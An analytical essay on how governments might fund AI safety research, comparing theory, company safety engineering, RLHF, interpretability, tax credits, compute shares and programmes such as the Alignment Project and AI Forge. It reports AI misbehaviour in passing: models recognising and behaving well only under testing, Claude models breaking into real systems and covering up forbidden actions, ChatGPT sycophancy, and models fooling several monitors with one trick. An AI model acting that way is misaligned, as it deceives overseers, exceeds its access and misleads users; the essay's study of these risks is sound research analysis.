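Mathematicians can check whether a theorem is correct, as the repair of the debate proof shows, but not whether it will matter for AI. Logical induction solved a hard problem elegantly, and ten years later its value for safety is still unclear. Resolution, which is itself raising money for theory, concedes that no existing theory non-profit has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. Defenders can reply that they expected this, because the theory is meant for systems that do not exist yet. That may be true, but defenders of a useless programme could say the same. Peer review is only a partial remedy, because reviewers from the same small field may share the applicants' assumptions.

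Christiano answers that theory is a backup plan. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks they could fail together, because a sufficiently capable model might learn to game any training process and deceive the people monitoring it. More money for those methods would then achieve little, while a different approach might still work. This argument does not depend on theory coming first in most technologies, or even on theoretical alignment work being likely to succeed.

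Funding theory as insurance against the failure of existing methods can still be a worse use of money than helping developers apply those methods. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that existing methods can work in principle, and an 80 per cent chance that developers would then apply them well. A grant that raised the second figure to 85 per cent would raise the overall chance of success by 3.75 percentage points. If the same grant went to theory and created a 10 per cent chance of finding an alternative should existing methods prove unworkable, it would add 2.5 points. Theory would be the better choice only if the grant for applied work added less than that. For example, if companies already spent heavily on the same work, the grant might raise the 80 per cent to only 82, adding 1.5 points.

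These figures are illustrative, and the one for theory is generous. Christiano gave his 10 per cent estimate while recruiting for ARC, and it covers everything ARC might achieve, not what one more grant would add. He also thinks it quite likely that existing methods could work but developers will apply them badly, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

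Insurance also works only if the alternatives don't all fail for the same reason. Resolution plans to cover several fields, including learning theory, game theory and debate, and to give its research directors substantial autonomy. Housing these fields in one organisation should help researchers share ideas, but it could also spread the same mistaken assumptions. A government that wants insurance has some reason to fund rival groups modestly too, and to agree with each one beforehand what result would justify the next grant. For ARC, the result could be a successful prediction about a small trained network. For debate, it could be a theorem about how real judges make mistakes, followed by an experiment with people.

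Fox argues that even failure would be informative, since politicians ought to know if a major effort to solve alignment has achieved nothing. But failure could mean that the problem is insoluble or only that the researchers chose the wrong approach. A proof of what a method cannot do, such as the limit Li and colleagues found for debate, is much easier to interpret.

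## Should public money support safety engineering inside AI companies?

Unlike theorists, supporters of safety engineering can point to safeguards that people already use. Their argument follows Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model, although they rarely name it. Many faults appear only once people build and use a capable AI system. Company staff usually see these faults first, and they have access to the training data, the model's internal workings and usage records. They can try a remedy in the next version, and if it fails, they already know which fault research has to explain.

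OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026) comes close to making this argument. OpenAI writes that iterative deployment (raising capabilities gradually while strengthening safeguards) "helps surface problems early" and gives concrete evidence of what works. But OpenAI also announces a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers, because "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It wants them to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not suit any company's plans, and that would still matter if today's methods failed on more capable systems. Christiano makes much the same case for theory as a backup plan.

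In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models because the most serious problems may arise only in very capable systems, some safety methods work only on large models, and methods that work on small models may fail on larger ones. The company acknowledged that building such models could speed up a dangerous race.

The history of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, supports Anthropic's argument. Researchers had discussed the possibility for years, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody observed more than minor examples before 2025. That year Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at spotting tests. When Anthropic's researchers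 suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The suppression could itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt this. The researchers could not have done this work on a small model that never noticed tests.

However, this is an argument for access to frontier models, which companies can also give to outsiders. Nor are company staff always the first to see a fault. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit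 of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents about earlier models, but finding them had not been enough to fix them. It has since begun research into how such faults arise in training, as the chain-linked model would predict.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known product of company safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers use people's choices between pairs of examples to train a second model, the reward model, to score each example. If one example scores d points more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or about 73 per cent for a one-point difference. Researchers then train the original system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

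This method needs little human work. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to video games and simulated robots, and estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labor at the American minimum wage. The researchers, who included Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

The 2017 research team wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, such as a good backflip. It was not responding to a faulty product. The team also built on academic work, including a formal framework for learning from preferences that other researchers published in 2012. Stokes would probably have called this stage use-inspired.

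The chain-linked model fits the later history better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed within a year, and hundreds of millions of people came to use products that relied on the method.

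In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Trials with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

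Deployment revealed the sycophancy, and OpenAI's engineers removed it quickly. But Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had already shown that people, and the reward models that imitate them, sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI had no test based on this public knowledge. De Havilland had similarly known about metal fatigue but misjudged the stress at the Comet's windows. More research would not necessarily have helped OpenAI, and users' ratings had made the sycophancy worse.

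Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more for safety or for capability. Critics argue that it made chatbots commercially successful, intensified the race between companies, and taught models to look well behaved without making them so. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that safety researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as supervising work that people cannot check. He also thought companies would soon have developed something similar without the safety researchers.

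If Christiano is right about that, a public grant for the method would have added little, and if the critics are right, it would have subsidised the race. Either way, this safety engineering success is a poor example of what governments should fund.

### Two interpretability teams change course

Interpretability is a harder case because company researchers began with a basic research question. Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out to reverse-engineer neural networks, but both have since prioritized more practical work.

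Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained their change in December 2025. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. Accuracy improved, but they could not tell how much accuracy they needed or what the improvement meant.

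The DeepMind team learned more by trying to use the features. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, Anthropic's researchers got the best results from a much simpler method, which compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts. The DeepMind team now starts with simple methods, tests each idea on a concrete task, and aims to drop a line of research after two weeks if it shows no promise.

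*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly pursued a complete account of how networks work. It now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigators needed to know why models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning reveals less.

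The newer work includes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods and released versions of the tool for openly available models, so outsiders benefit too.

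These changes could mean that basic research did not yield worthwhile results. The DeepMind team says it was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards complete reverse-engineering, and it still considers that goal far out of reach. Its useful results came from partial understanding. A government that took over the abandoned research might be disappointed too.

Companies may also have left a gap for public funders. Both teams want results soon, partly because AI is advancing quickly, and a company under that pressure may drop research that would be useful only later. Nanda and colleagues deny that Google pushed them into the change. They accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and they mostly argue about what one more researcher should do, given how many already prefer curiosity-driven work. One commenter on the post objected that Newton and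 Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

The most direct evidence that the abandoned goal may be achievable comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped start the field of interpretability and works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought that networks packed unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Cammarata now believes that he and others misread the evidence. In one image-recognition network, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense to the researchers who first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them made sense. From a preliminary audit of a large language model,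 he estimates that about 90 per cent of the cases examined had one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from enough to predict what billions of connections will do together. But his results weaken the claim that basic interpretability can make no further progress, and they show that outsiders can do this work on models whose developers publish them and that private investors will fund some of it. A government could reasonably offer modest grants for ambitious interpretability and ask each team to predict a model's behaviour in a way that simpler methods cannot. The companies' change of priorities is a reason to look for a gap, but does not show how large the gap is or whether filling it would be worth the cost.

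### Does the public need to pay?

Even if company staff are the best people to do a piece of safety research, their employer may be willing to pay for it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic did this without a grant, so a subsidy for the same projects would probably have replaced the company's own money. However, a company that makes such a choice voluntarily can also reverse it.

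The best-known evidence that grants to companies work comes from much smaller firms. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the same kind of cut-off comparison as the NIH study to examine the US Department of Energy's grants for small businesses. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, and increased its patents and revenue. The later grants of about $1 million that some firms won had much less effect. The first grants were most helpful to young firms that were short of money, apparently because they enabled these firms to build a prototype and prove that their technology worked.

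Howell's results are better evidence for grants to start-ups that build safety tools than for grants to frontier AI companies. A $150,000 grant would be about 0.003 per cent of OpenAI's estimated research spending in 2024, and OpenAI hardly needs a prototype to attract investors' attention.

Hall and Van Reenen (2000), in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, reviewed studies from several countries and concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads to roughly a dollar of extra research. That is an average over many industries, and the response depends on what limits a firm's research. If an AI company is short of experienced safety researchers or computing power, a tax credit may not get it much more of either. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of American research spending went into higher salaries.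 Because so few people have experience in AI safety, a subsidy could also draw them away from universities and institutes.

Public money could add more by paying companies to share their work. A safety team may build a good tool for its own models but have no reason to document it, adapt it to other systems, or answer outsiders' questions. Funding these tasks could cost far less than the original research and benefit every other developer.

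### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers | Government, from companies' proposals | It may replace the company's own money |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | The company | The company can relabel ordinary work as safety research |
| Matched funding | Taxpayers and companies | Mostly the companies | The money follows the companies' interests |
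| Procurement | Taxpayers | Government sets a test and the company chooses how to pass it | Somebody must be able to specify the result |
| Required spending | Companies and their customers | The company | The company can meet the target with work of little value |
| Required compute share | Companies and their customers | The company | Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart |

A tax credit could be very expensive for what it adds. Suppose a company already spends $1 billion on safety, and a 20 per cent credit persuades it to spend $1.1 billion. The government pays $220 million for $100 million of extra research. If the credit covered only the increase, it would cost $20 million, but the company would then gain even more from calling other work safety research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that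 about a quarter of the extra research firms reported in response to one Chinese tax incentive was relabelled. Other work would be even easier to relabel as safety research, because the boundaries of safety are unclear. A credit would also do little for a company that makes a loss and owes no tax, unless the government paid the credit in cash.

Matched funding treats companies' willingness to contribute as a sign that research is useful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes quadratic financing, which rewards projects that several companies support. The government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the total to get the project's budget. If three companies contribute $1 million each, the budget is (√1 + √1 + √1)² = $9 million, so the government adds $6 million to their $3 million. If one company contributes all $3 million, the government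 adds nothing.

This rule directs public money towards research that benefits several companies, but on its own it would favour whatever the companies jointly want, including better products. Trout therefore combines it with compulsory government insurance. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk, which would give them a reason to support research that lowered their fees. The proposal also needs rules against collusion, which would be hard to enforce when only a handful of companies take part.

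OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that Britain's AI Security Institute created, and says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects. This reverses the usual direction of matched funding, because a company is paying about a fifth of the cost of a government-run programme for outside researchers. A subsidy for company safety teams would instead use public money to support work that companies control.

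Procurement avoids some of the problems with grants, because a government can withhold payment until a safeguard passes a demanding test. In its HACMS programme, DARPA similarly had hackers attack the vehicles it had paid researchers to protect. A government that buys AI systems for hospitals or benefit offices could require low rates of flattery and invented facts, which would give companies a better signal than users' ratings. Procurement works well for faults that people can already measure, but poorly for research into whether a future model might deceive its testers, since nobody knows what a successful product would look like.

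### Required spending and compute shares

Governments could also require companies to fund this work themselves. In a 2024 Science article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They based the figure on their view that safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding, not on a calculation of what the research would achieve.

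Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines what an AI company would give up by devoting more of its computing power to safety research. Gan models one company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, starting at 50, 5 and 45 per cent respectively. At that split, the company takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, and has a 75 per cent chance of losing control along the way. Gan took the risk figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

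In the model, safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk, with diminishing returns. Half of the learning at the starting point needs no dedicated computing power and can come, for example, from studying AI systems already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan mainly asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them a worse service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but delays better models and the day when customers can use the computing power that capability research no longer needs. On Gan's baseline assumptions, customers are the better source if they will get more than 63.5 per cent of all computing power once capability research is finished. Below that level, capability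 research should contribute too.

If customers gave up 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the 18 months, safety could receive nearly 15 per cent of computing power throughout. With more of the safety work done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

Gan's formulas also allow a rough estimate of the effects of the proposal in Science, if a third of the research budget means a third of the computing power used for research. Capability and safety research together start with 55 per cent of all computing power. Safety gets 5 of those 55 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the research total. Moving about 13 points from capability research to safety would raise safety's share to a third and delay the final milestone by just under two months. Reaching a third by taking computing power only from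 customers would reduce the value of their services by about a quarter over the period.

These prices depend on untested assumptions, especially about how much safety knowledge extra computing power produces. The model also assumes that danger ends at the final milestone, and it represents rival companies only through a limit on delay. The answer to who should pay also depends on the figures used. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the model treats all of that as research, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it freed.

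Voluntary commitments have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superintelligence team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured. It later disbanded the team, which Fortune reported had never received that much. A legal requirement would be harder to abandon, but somebody would have to enforce it. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that does little to show whether the training is for safety. An inspector who watched OpenAI develop reinforcement learning from human feedback could have classified it as safety work or not.

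## Does use-inspired research resolve the choice?

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an essay written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, proposes a way to avoid choosing between theory and safety engineering. It makes the clearest explicit use of an innovation model in the debate over AI safety funding. Following Stokes, it recommends use-inspired basic research, and it suggests that much of the field work toward the safety case that developers of very capable AI will eventually need.

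### A safety case nobody can write yet

The essay starts from nuclear power, citing an American benchmark that designers of a new reactor should show its core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the safeguards that might stop it. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in 50. This sequence would damage the core about once in 5 million years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all such sequences and compare the total with the benchmark.

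According to the essay, nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for advanced AI, because no mature science explains how a model might fail or how likely each failure is. It compares the attempt to estimating a reactor's risk without understanding nuclear physics. The vetoed Californian bill would have required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities, but the essay criticizes it for barely explaining what those were. The essay proposes that basic researchers draw questions from the gaps in the safety case.

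The essay borrows the idea of a "trading zone" from the historian of science Peter Galison. In a trading zone, groups with different training cooperate on one object without agreeing on what it means, as physicists and engineers did on radio equipment in the Second World War. Here the object would be the safety case. People who test AI systems would have to build it, basic researchers would look for the questions it leaves open, and legislators would turn it into a legal standard.

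Some basic researchers would need help to take part. Engineers can see why interpretability matters for safety, but few can follow agent foundations, so the essay recommends having people translate it for them. Computational mechanics, which began in physics, seemed irrelevant to AI safety until outsiders showed that it could help with interpretability. The essay also recommends scouting for useful work in other fields. Translators and scouts are cheap compared with research programmes, and a government could pay for them whichever model of innovation it preferred.

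### Pasteur, Maxwell, Shannon and the reactor

The essay's historical examples support it unevenly. Pasteur is a good choice. In 1856 a distiller in Lille asked him why some of his beetroot alcohol was spoiling, and the investigation grew into a general account of fermentation. But that investigation also drew on research that was not use-inspired. Pasteur had made his name studying the shapes of crystals, with no product in mind, and that work helped him to suspect that living things caused fermentation.

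The essay is mostly wrong to claim that James Clerk Maxwell developed his theory of electromagnetism because engineers needed better transmission cables. Maxwell set out in the 1850s to put Michael Faraday's ideas about electric and magnetic fields into mathematics. Telegraphy did influence him, since he later helped establish the standard unit of electrical resistance that cable engineers wanted. But the claim would be much truer of William Thomson, who analysed signals in undersea cables, and Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph operator who rewrote Maxwell's equations in their modern form.

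Claude Shannon is a better example, although not quite for the reason given. The essay traces information theory to wartime work on secure communication. Shannon did such work at Bell Labs, but he had already written to Vannevar Bush in early 1939 about his interest in a general theory of transmitting messages. He developed the theory at a telephone company with an obvious use for it, so it still belongs with Pasteur's work. Shannon published his limit on how fast a noisy channel can carry messages reliably in 1948. Engineers had no practical codes that came close to it until the 1990s, and developers who need a safety case may not be able to wait that long.

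The reactor comparison also supports basic research less than it seems to. Engineers can use nuclear physics to calculate how much heat a core gives off after it shuts down, but they need records of valves to estimate how often one sticks. The first full risk estimate of this kind appeared in 1975, 18 years after American companies began running commercial reactors. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a stuck valve and operators who misread what was happening, and neither resulted from a gap in nuclear physics. Even with a mature science of AI, a safety case would therefore need a record of how real safeguards fail, which safety engineers collect.

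The comparison also supports the essay's argument in a way the essay does not mention. Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Three monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 100 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But an AI model that had found a way to fool one monitor might fool all three with the same trick, and the true figure could then be close to one in 100. Reactors also have common causes of failure, such as floods, but an AI model might actively search for weaknesses. Test records from well-behaved models would not reveal the problem, so developers would have to understand why monitors fail. That is a basic question with an immediate use, and a good example of the research the essay advocates.

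The essay gives no such examples because it leaves the details of the future safety case to later work. Until somebody writes a safety case detailed enough to expose its gaps, a funder who accepts the whole argument will not know which projects to choose. AISI's planned safety-case sketches are one attempt to supply that detail.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also leads the largest public programme that resembles the essay's proposal. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and later grew to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and the project funded 60, fewer than 8 per cent of the total. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

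The programme is not presented as an application of Stokes's idea, so the resemblance is an inference. Charlotte Deane, head of the British research council for engineering and physical sciences, comes closest to drawing the connection when she says in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the partnership bridges "the gap between fundamental discovery science and the practical challenges of AI alignment". Stokes might have replied that good research often has no such gap.

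AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria. A proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team should be likely to deliver it. Usefulness counts twice, because a relevant proposal must serve the fund's research priorities and an actionable one should have tangible outputs and a path to practical impact. Applicants should also consider what industry or regulators need. Fundamental understanding carries less weight, because a relevant proposal can either fill gaps in existing knowledge or offer insights that policymakers and practitioners can act on. A proposal for an innovative safeguard could meet all five criteria without adding to general understanding, so the criteria admit purely applied research (Edison's quadrant) as readily as use-inspired basic research (Pasteur's quadrant).

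The agenda leaves more room for theorists than the criteria do. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to, and to design systems that do not try. It lists questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and invites readers to go straight to their own field. AISI quotes Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who advises the fund, as saying that provable guarantees are fundamental because AI is an attractive target for attack. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a researcher AISI assigned to them, before a separate panel judged them. This arrangement is close to a trading zone, with the safety specialist explaining the use and the mathematician or economist explaining what might be provable.

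The terms of payment fit basic research less well. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects, and only 4 to 6 months for those that AISI pays for directly. Work with a defined outcome and a deadline would count as development under Narayanamurti and Odumosu's distinction. A mathematician can promise to deliver a report by a set date, but cannot promise to prove a theorem by then. The terms are therefore harmless if the milestones are reports, but if they are results, researchers have good reason to choose problems they already know how to solve.

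AISI at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An economist or physicist who has just moved into alignment on a two-year grant may need another grant to stay in the field, and a single large round cannot provide it.

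### Three grants on Stokes's grid

AISI describes three of the 60 grants in some detail. It chose them to show the range of the portfolio, so they aren't evidence of how common each kind of project is, but they are a useful test of whether Stokes's two questions can be used to sort real proposals.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board. LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it, so the model can separate fact from opinion. Another part pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them, similar to how debate sets two AI systems against each other. The two components communicate in ordinary language so people can follow, and LawZero trains the checker to minimize its tendency to pursue its own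 aims.

On this description, Scientist AI fits best in Edison's quadrant, because the team is making design choices for a particular kind of system. A reader who knows the reason for the design might put it in Pasteur's quadrant instead. It is an open question whether a system can become extremely good at judging what is true without acquiring goals, and building one is a way to find out.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead a project on mechanism and information design, the study of how rules, incentives and access to information shape behaviour. They will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what happens when designers can choose what it remembers. Unlike a person, an AI agent could forget on command. For example, it might inspect a secret finding, decide what it is worth, and erase it if the owner rejected its offer. That would avoid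 the difficulty Arrow saw in selling knowledge.

This project seems to belong in Pasteur's quadrant, since it seeks a general theory and promises tools for policymakers and developers. But another reader could put it in Bohr's quadrant. Economists would find a theory of agents with adjustable memories interesting even if nobody used it to control an AI system, and the project might include a safety application mainly because the fund asks for one.

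At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves somewhat like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and comes to rest in a valley nobody can predict. Their method removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving, and physicists can calculate how much time it should spend in each region. They will test the method at a meaningful scale and study whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions.

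This project is the clearest case for Pasteur's quadrant. Kline and Rosenberg would also recognise it as an attempt to make a science predictive enough to spare designers some trial and error. But the team will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance. A reader who gives that test more weight would put the project in Edison's quadrant, and might call it capability research. Stokes's grid records whether a use inspired the work, but not whether that use was safety.

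The fund also supports purer theory. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Benjamin Van Roy to formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. One could class the project with Bohr for its method or with Pasteur for its subject. All of these disputes are about the researcher's motive, which a funder can only infer from the proposal.

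### AI Forge

The American programme, AI Forge, has a much narrower intended use. DARPA announced it with the NSF on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with the government's centre for AI standards. University teams do the research, using models and computing power that frontier AI companies normally keep to themselves. Matthew Marge, its manager, says the programme is for work that needs both massive scale and depth, and that neither universities nor companies can easily do alone.

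In January 2026, officials brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on which problems needed solving. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the resulting 15 challenges in interpretability, control and robustness to attack, the areas that the AI Action Plan had named. DARPA intends to revise the list every six months. It describes the work as "foundational", but every challenge is based on something a military operator or certifying official would need. This is use-inspired research in nearly Stokes's sense, although the document doesn't invoke him.

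DARPA justifies the spending by saying that these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff" and are therefore underfunded. This is doubtful for whole fields, since interpretability and robustness were among the subjects on which AI companies published most in the 2024 count. It is more plausible for problems that only armed forces need solved, such as keeping information at different levels of secrecy apart. Many of the challenges lie in between. For example, a bank also wants to know why an AI agent moved money, and will pay a supplier who can explain it.

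The companies' part in choosing the problems makes the claim harder to assess. They know better than anyone what they are not working on, but they also have a reason to nominate work they would like someone else to pay for. DARPA tells them on its programme page that AI Forge lets them draw on leading university researchers for "pre-competitive" problems, which rivals can work on together before they compete over products. Such work usually has low appropriability, which favours public funding. DARPA also hopes the projects will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest in these directions themselves, much as Nelson's firm would.

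The programme has produced very little to judge so far. In August 2026, *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the software company that runs the programme's online forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first call for proposals had closed by then. Neither DARPA nor the forum appears to have announced an award since.

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
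|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Universities, non-profits and companies in many countries | American universities and military academies |
| Who defined the use | AISI, with a concern for severe risks from misaligned AI | Defence and intelligence agencies, with AI companies |
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle, not counting computing |
| Recommended or fixed length | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if AISI pays directly | 12 months |
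| Help besides money | Cloud computing and advice from AISI's researchers | Companies' models and computing power |
| Awards | 60 | None announced |

The Alignment Project and AI Forge both weaken the idea that use-inspired research naturally belongs in institutes. AISI shapes the Alignment Project, but most of the work happens elsewhere, and AI Forge excludes national laboratories and federally funded research centres. A government that adopts Stokes's category of use-inspired research still has to decide which organisations to fund.

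### Can any project claim a use?

A sceptic can say that the use-inspired category excludes almost nothing. Van Roy's general model, LawZero's design and a faster optimiser all have some connection to safe AI, and a competent applicant can describe it. Alignment Project applicants had 500 words to state their problem, and the published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist decisions. With more than 800 applications, reviewers had little chance to find out whether a use had shaped the research or only its description. Companies exploit the same weakness when they relabel ordinary work to claim a tax credit.

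Defenders can reply that a stated use helps researchers choose questions, and that a reviewer can test whether it has done so. The reviewer might ask what the team would do differently without that use. Bergemann and Morris might drop their study of how AI systems adapt to users and keep the one on memory, or they might change nothing, which would suggest that the use had not guided their choice of questions. A stricter test would require applicants to name the step in a safety case that their result would support, and the finding that would make the result useless for that purpose. AISI works with each shortlisted team for four weeks, which is long enough to ask such questions. The reply is convincing for a fund with expert staff, but a ministry that only adds "use-inspired" to its application form will mostly get better-written applications.

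Relabelling also does less harm with a research fund than with a tax credit, because a fund that mistakes excellent pure research for use-inspired research still gets excellent research. The greater danger is that the fund pays for work that is neither deep nor useful because the proposal made it seem to be both.

### Who chooses the use?

A more serious objection is that whoever defines the use steers the research. The two programmes overlap in subject but would judge some results differently. DARPA's report calls for containment that does not reduce a mission's effectiveness. It also argues that, for systems that keep learning while in use, "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", so researchers should make such systems secure. A funder worried about catastrophe might conclude that nobody should deploy them, because a model that changes after its safety case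 is complete may no longer match it. That funder would also welcome an AI system that stops whenever it is unsure, though such a system could get soldiers killed.

Some people in the field welcome the military's involvement. The post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which passes on a letter from Marge to the online forum LessWrong, calls the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military applications. Others would rather not improve military AI at all. Stokes's grid cannot settle this disagreement because it classifies research by whether it is aimed at a use, without distinguishing a weapon from a vaccine.

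Companies can also influence the choice. The Alignment Project's guidance let each funder in its coalition score applications by its own criteria. At the time, those funders included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI, which joined later, says it has no influence over the selection. Publishing how each funder scored the winning proposals would be a simple remedy.

The best reply to the objection is that somebody steers science anyway. When researchers choose their own questions, the tastes of senior colleagues and journal editors heavily influence the choice, and outsiders find those tastes harder to see than a published list of goals. Basic results also find uses beyond those their funders had in mind. Project Hindsight found the same four bodies of science behind many different weapons, and all four have large civilian uses. AI Forge expects its teams to release their work under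 permissive open-source licences, so a hospital could use an interpretability method that the military requested. But such reuse helps only with questions that somebody asks. If defence agencies and people worried about catastrophe set all the goals, nobody may pay to find out why an AI system wrongly refuses some people's benefit claims. Several funders with different uses in mind would reduce this risk more than one funder trying to be neutral.

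### Can a six-month list support long research?

AI Forge has already begun revising its list of challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows a second list, with nine challenges in four areas instead of 15 in three. Some questions only moved, such as how to check scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts, which went from interpretability to a new area called assurance. Others, including the security of systems that learn while in use, lost their own headings. The list would change twice during a 12-month project.

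Researchers may learn to avoid slow questions. Project Hindsight put the typical delay between basic research on an assigned problem and its use in a weapon at about nine years, and an American doctorate often takes five or more. A professor who cannot tell whether a topic will still be on the list next year will hesitate to give it to a student. The forum's rules let rejected teams revise their ideas and try again, but only if the ideas fit the new list.

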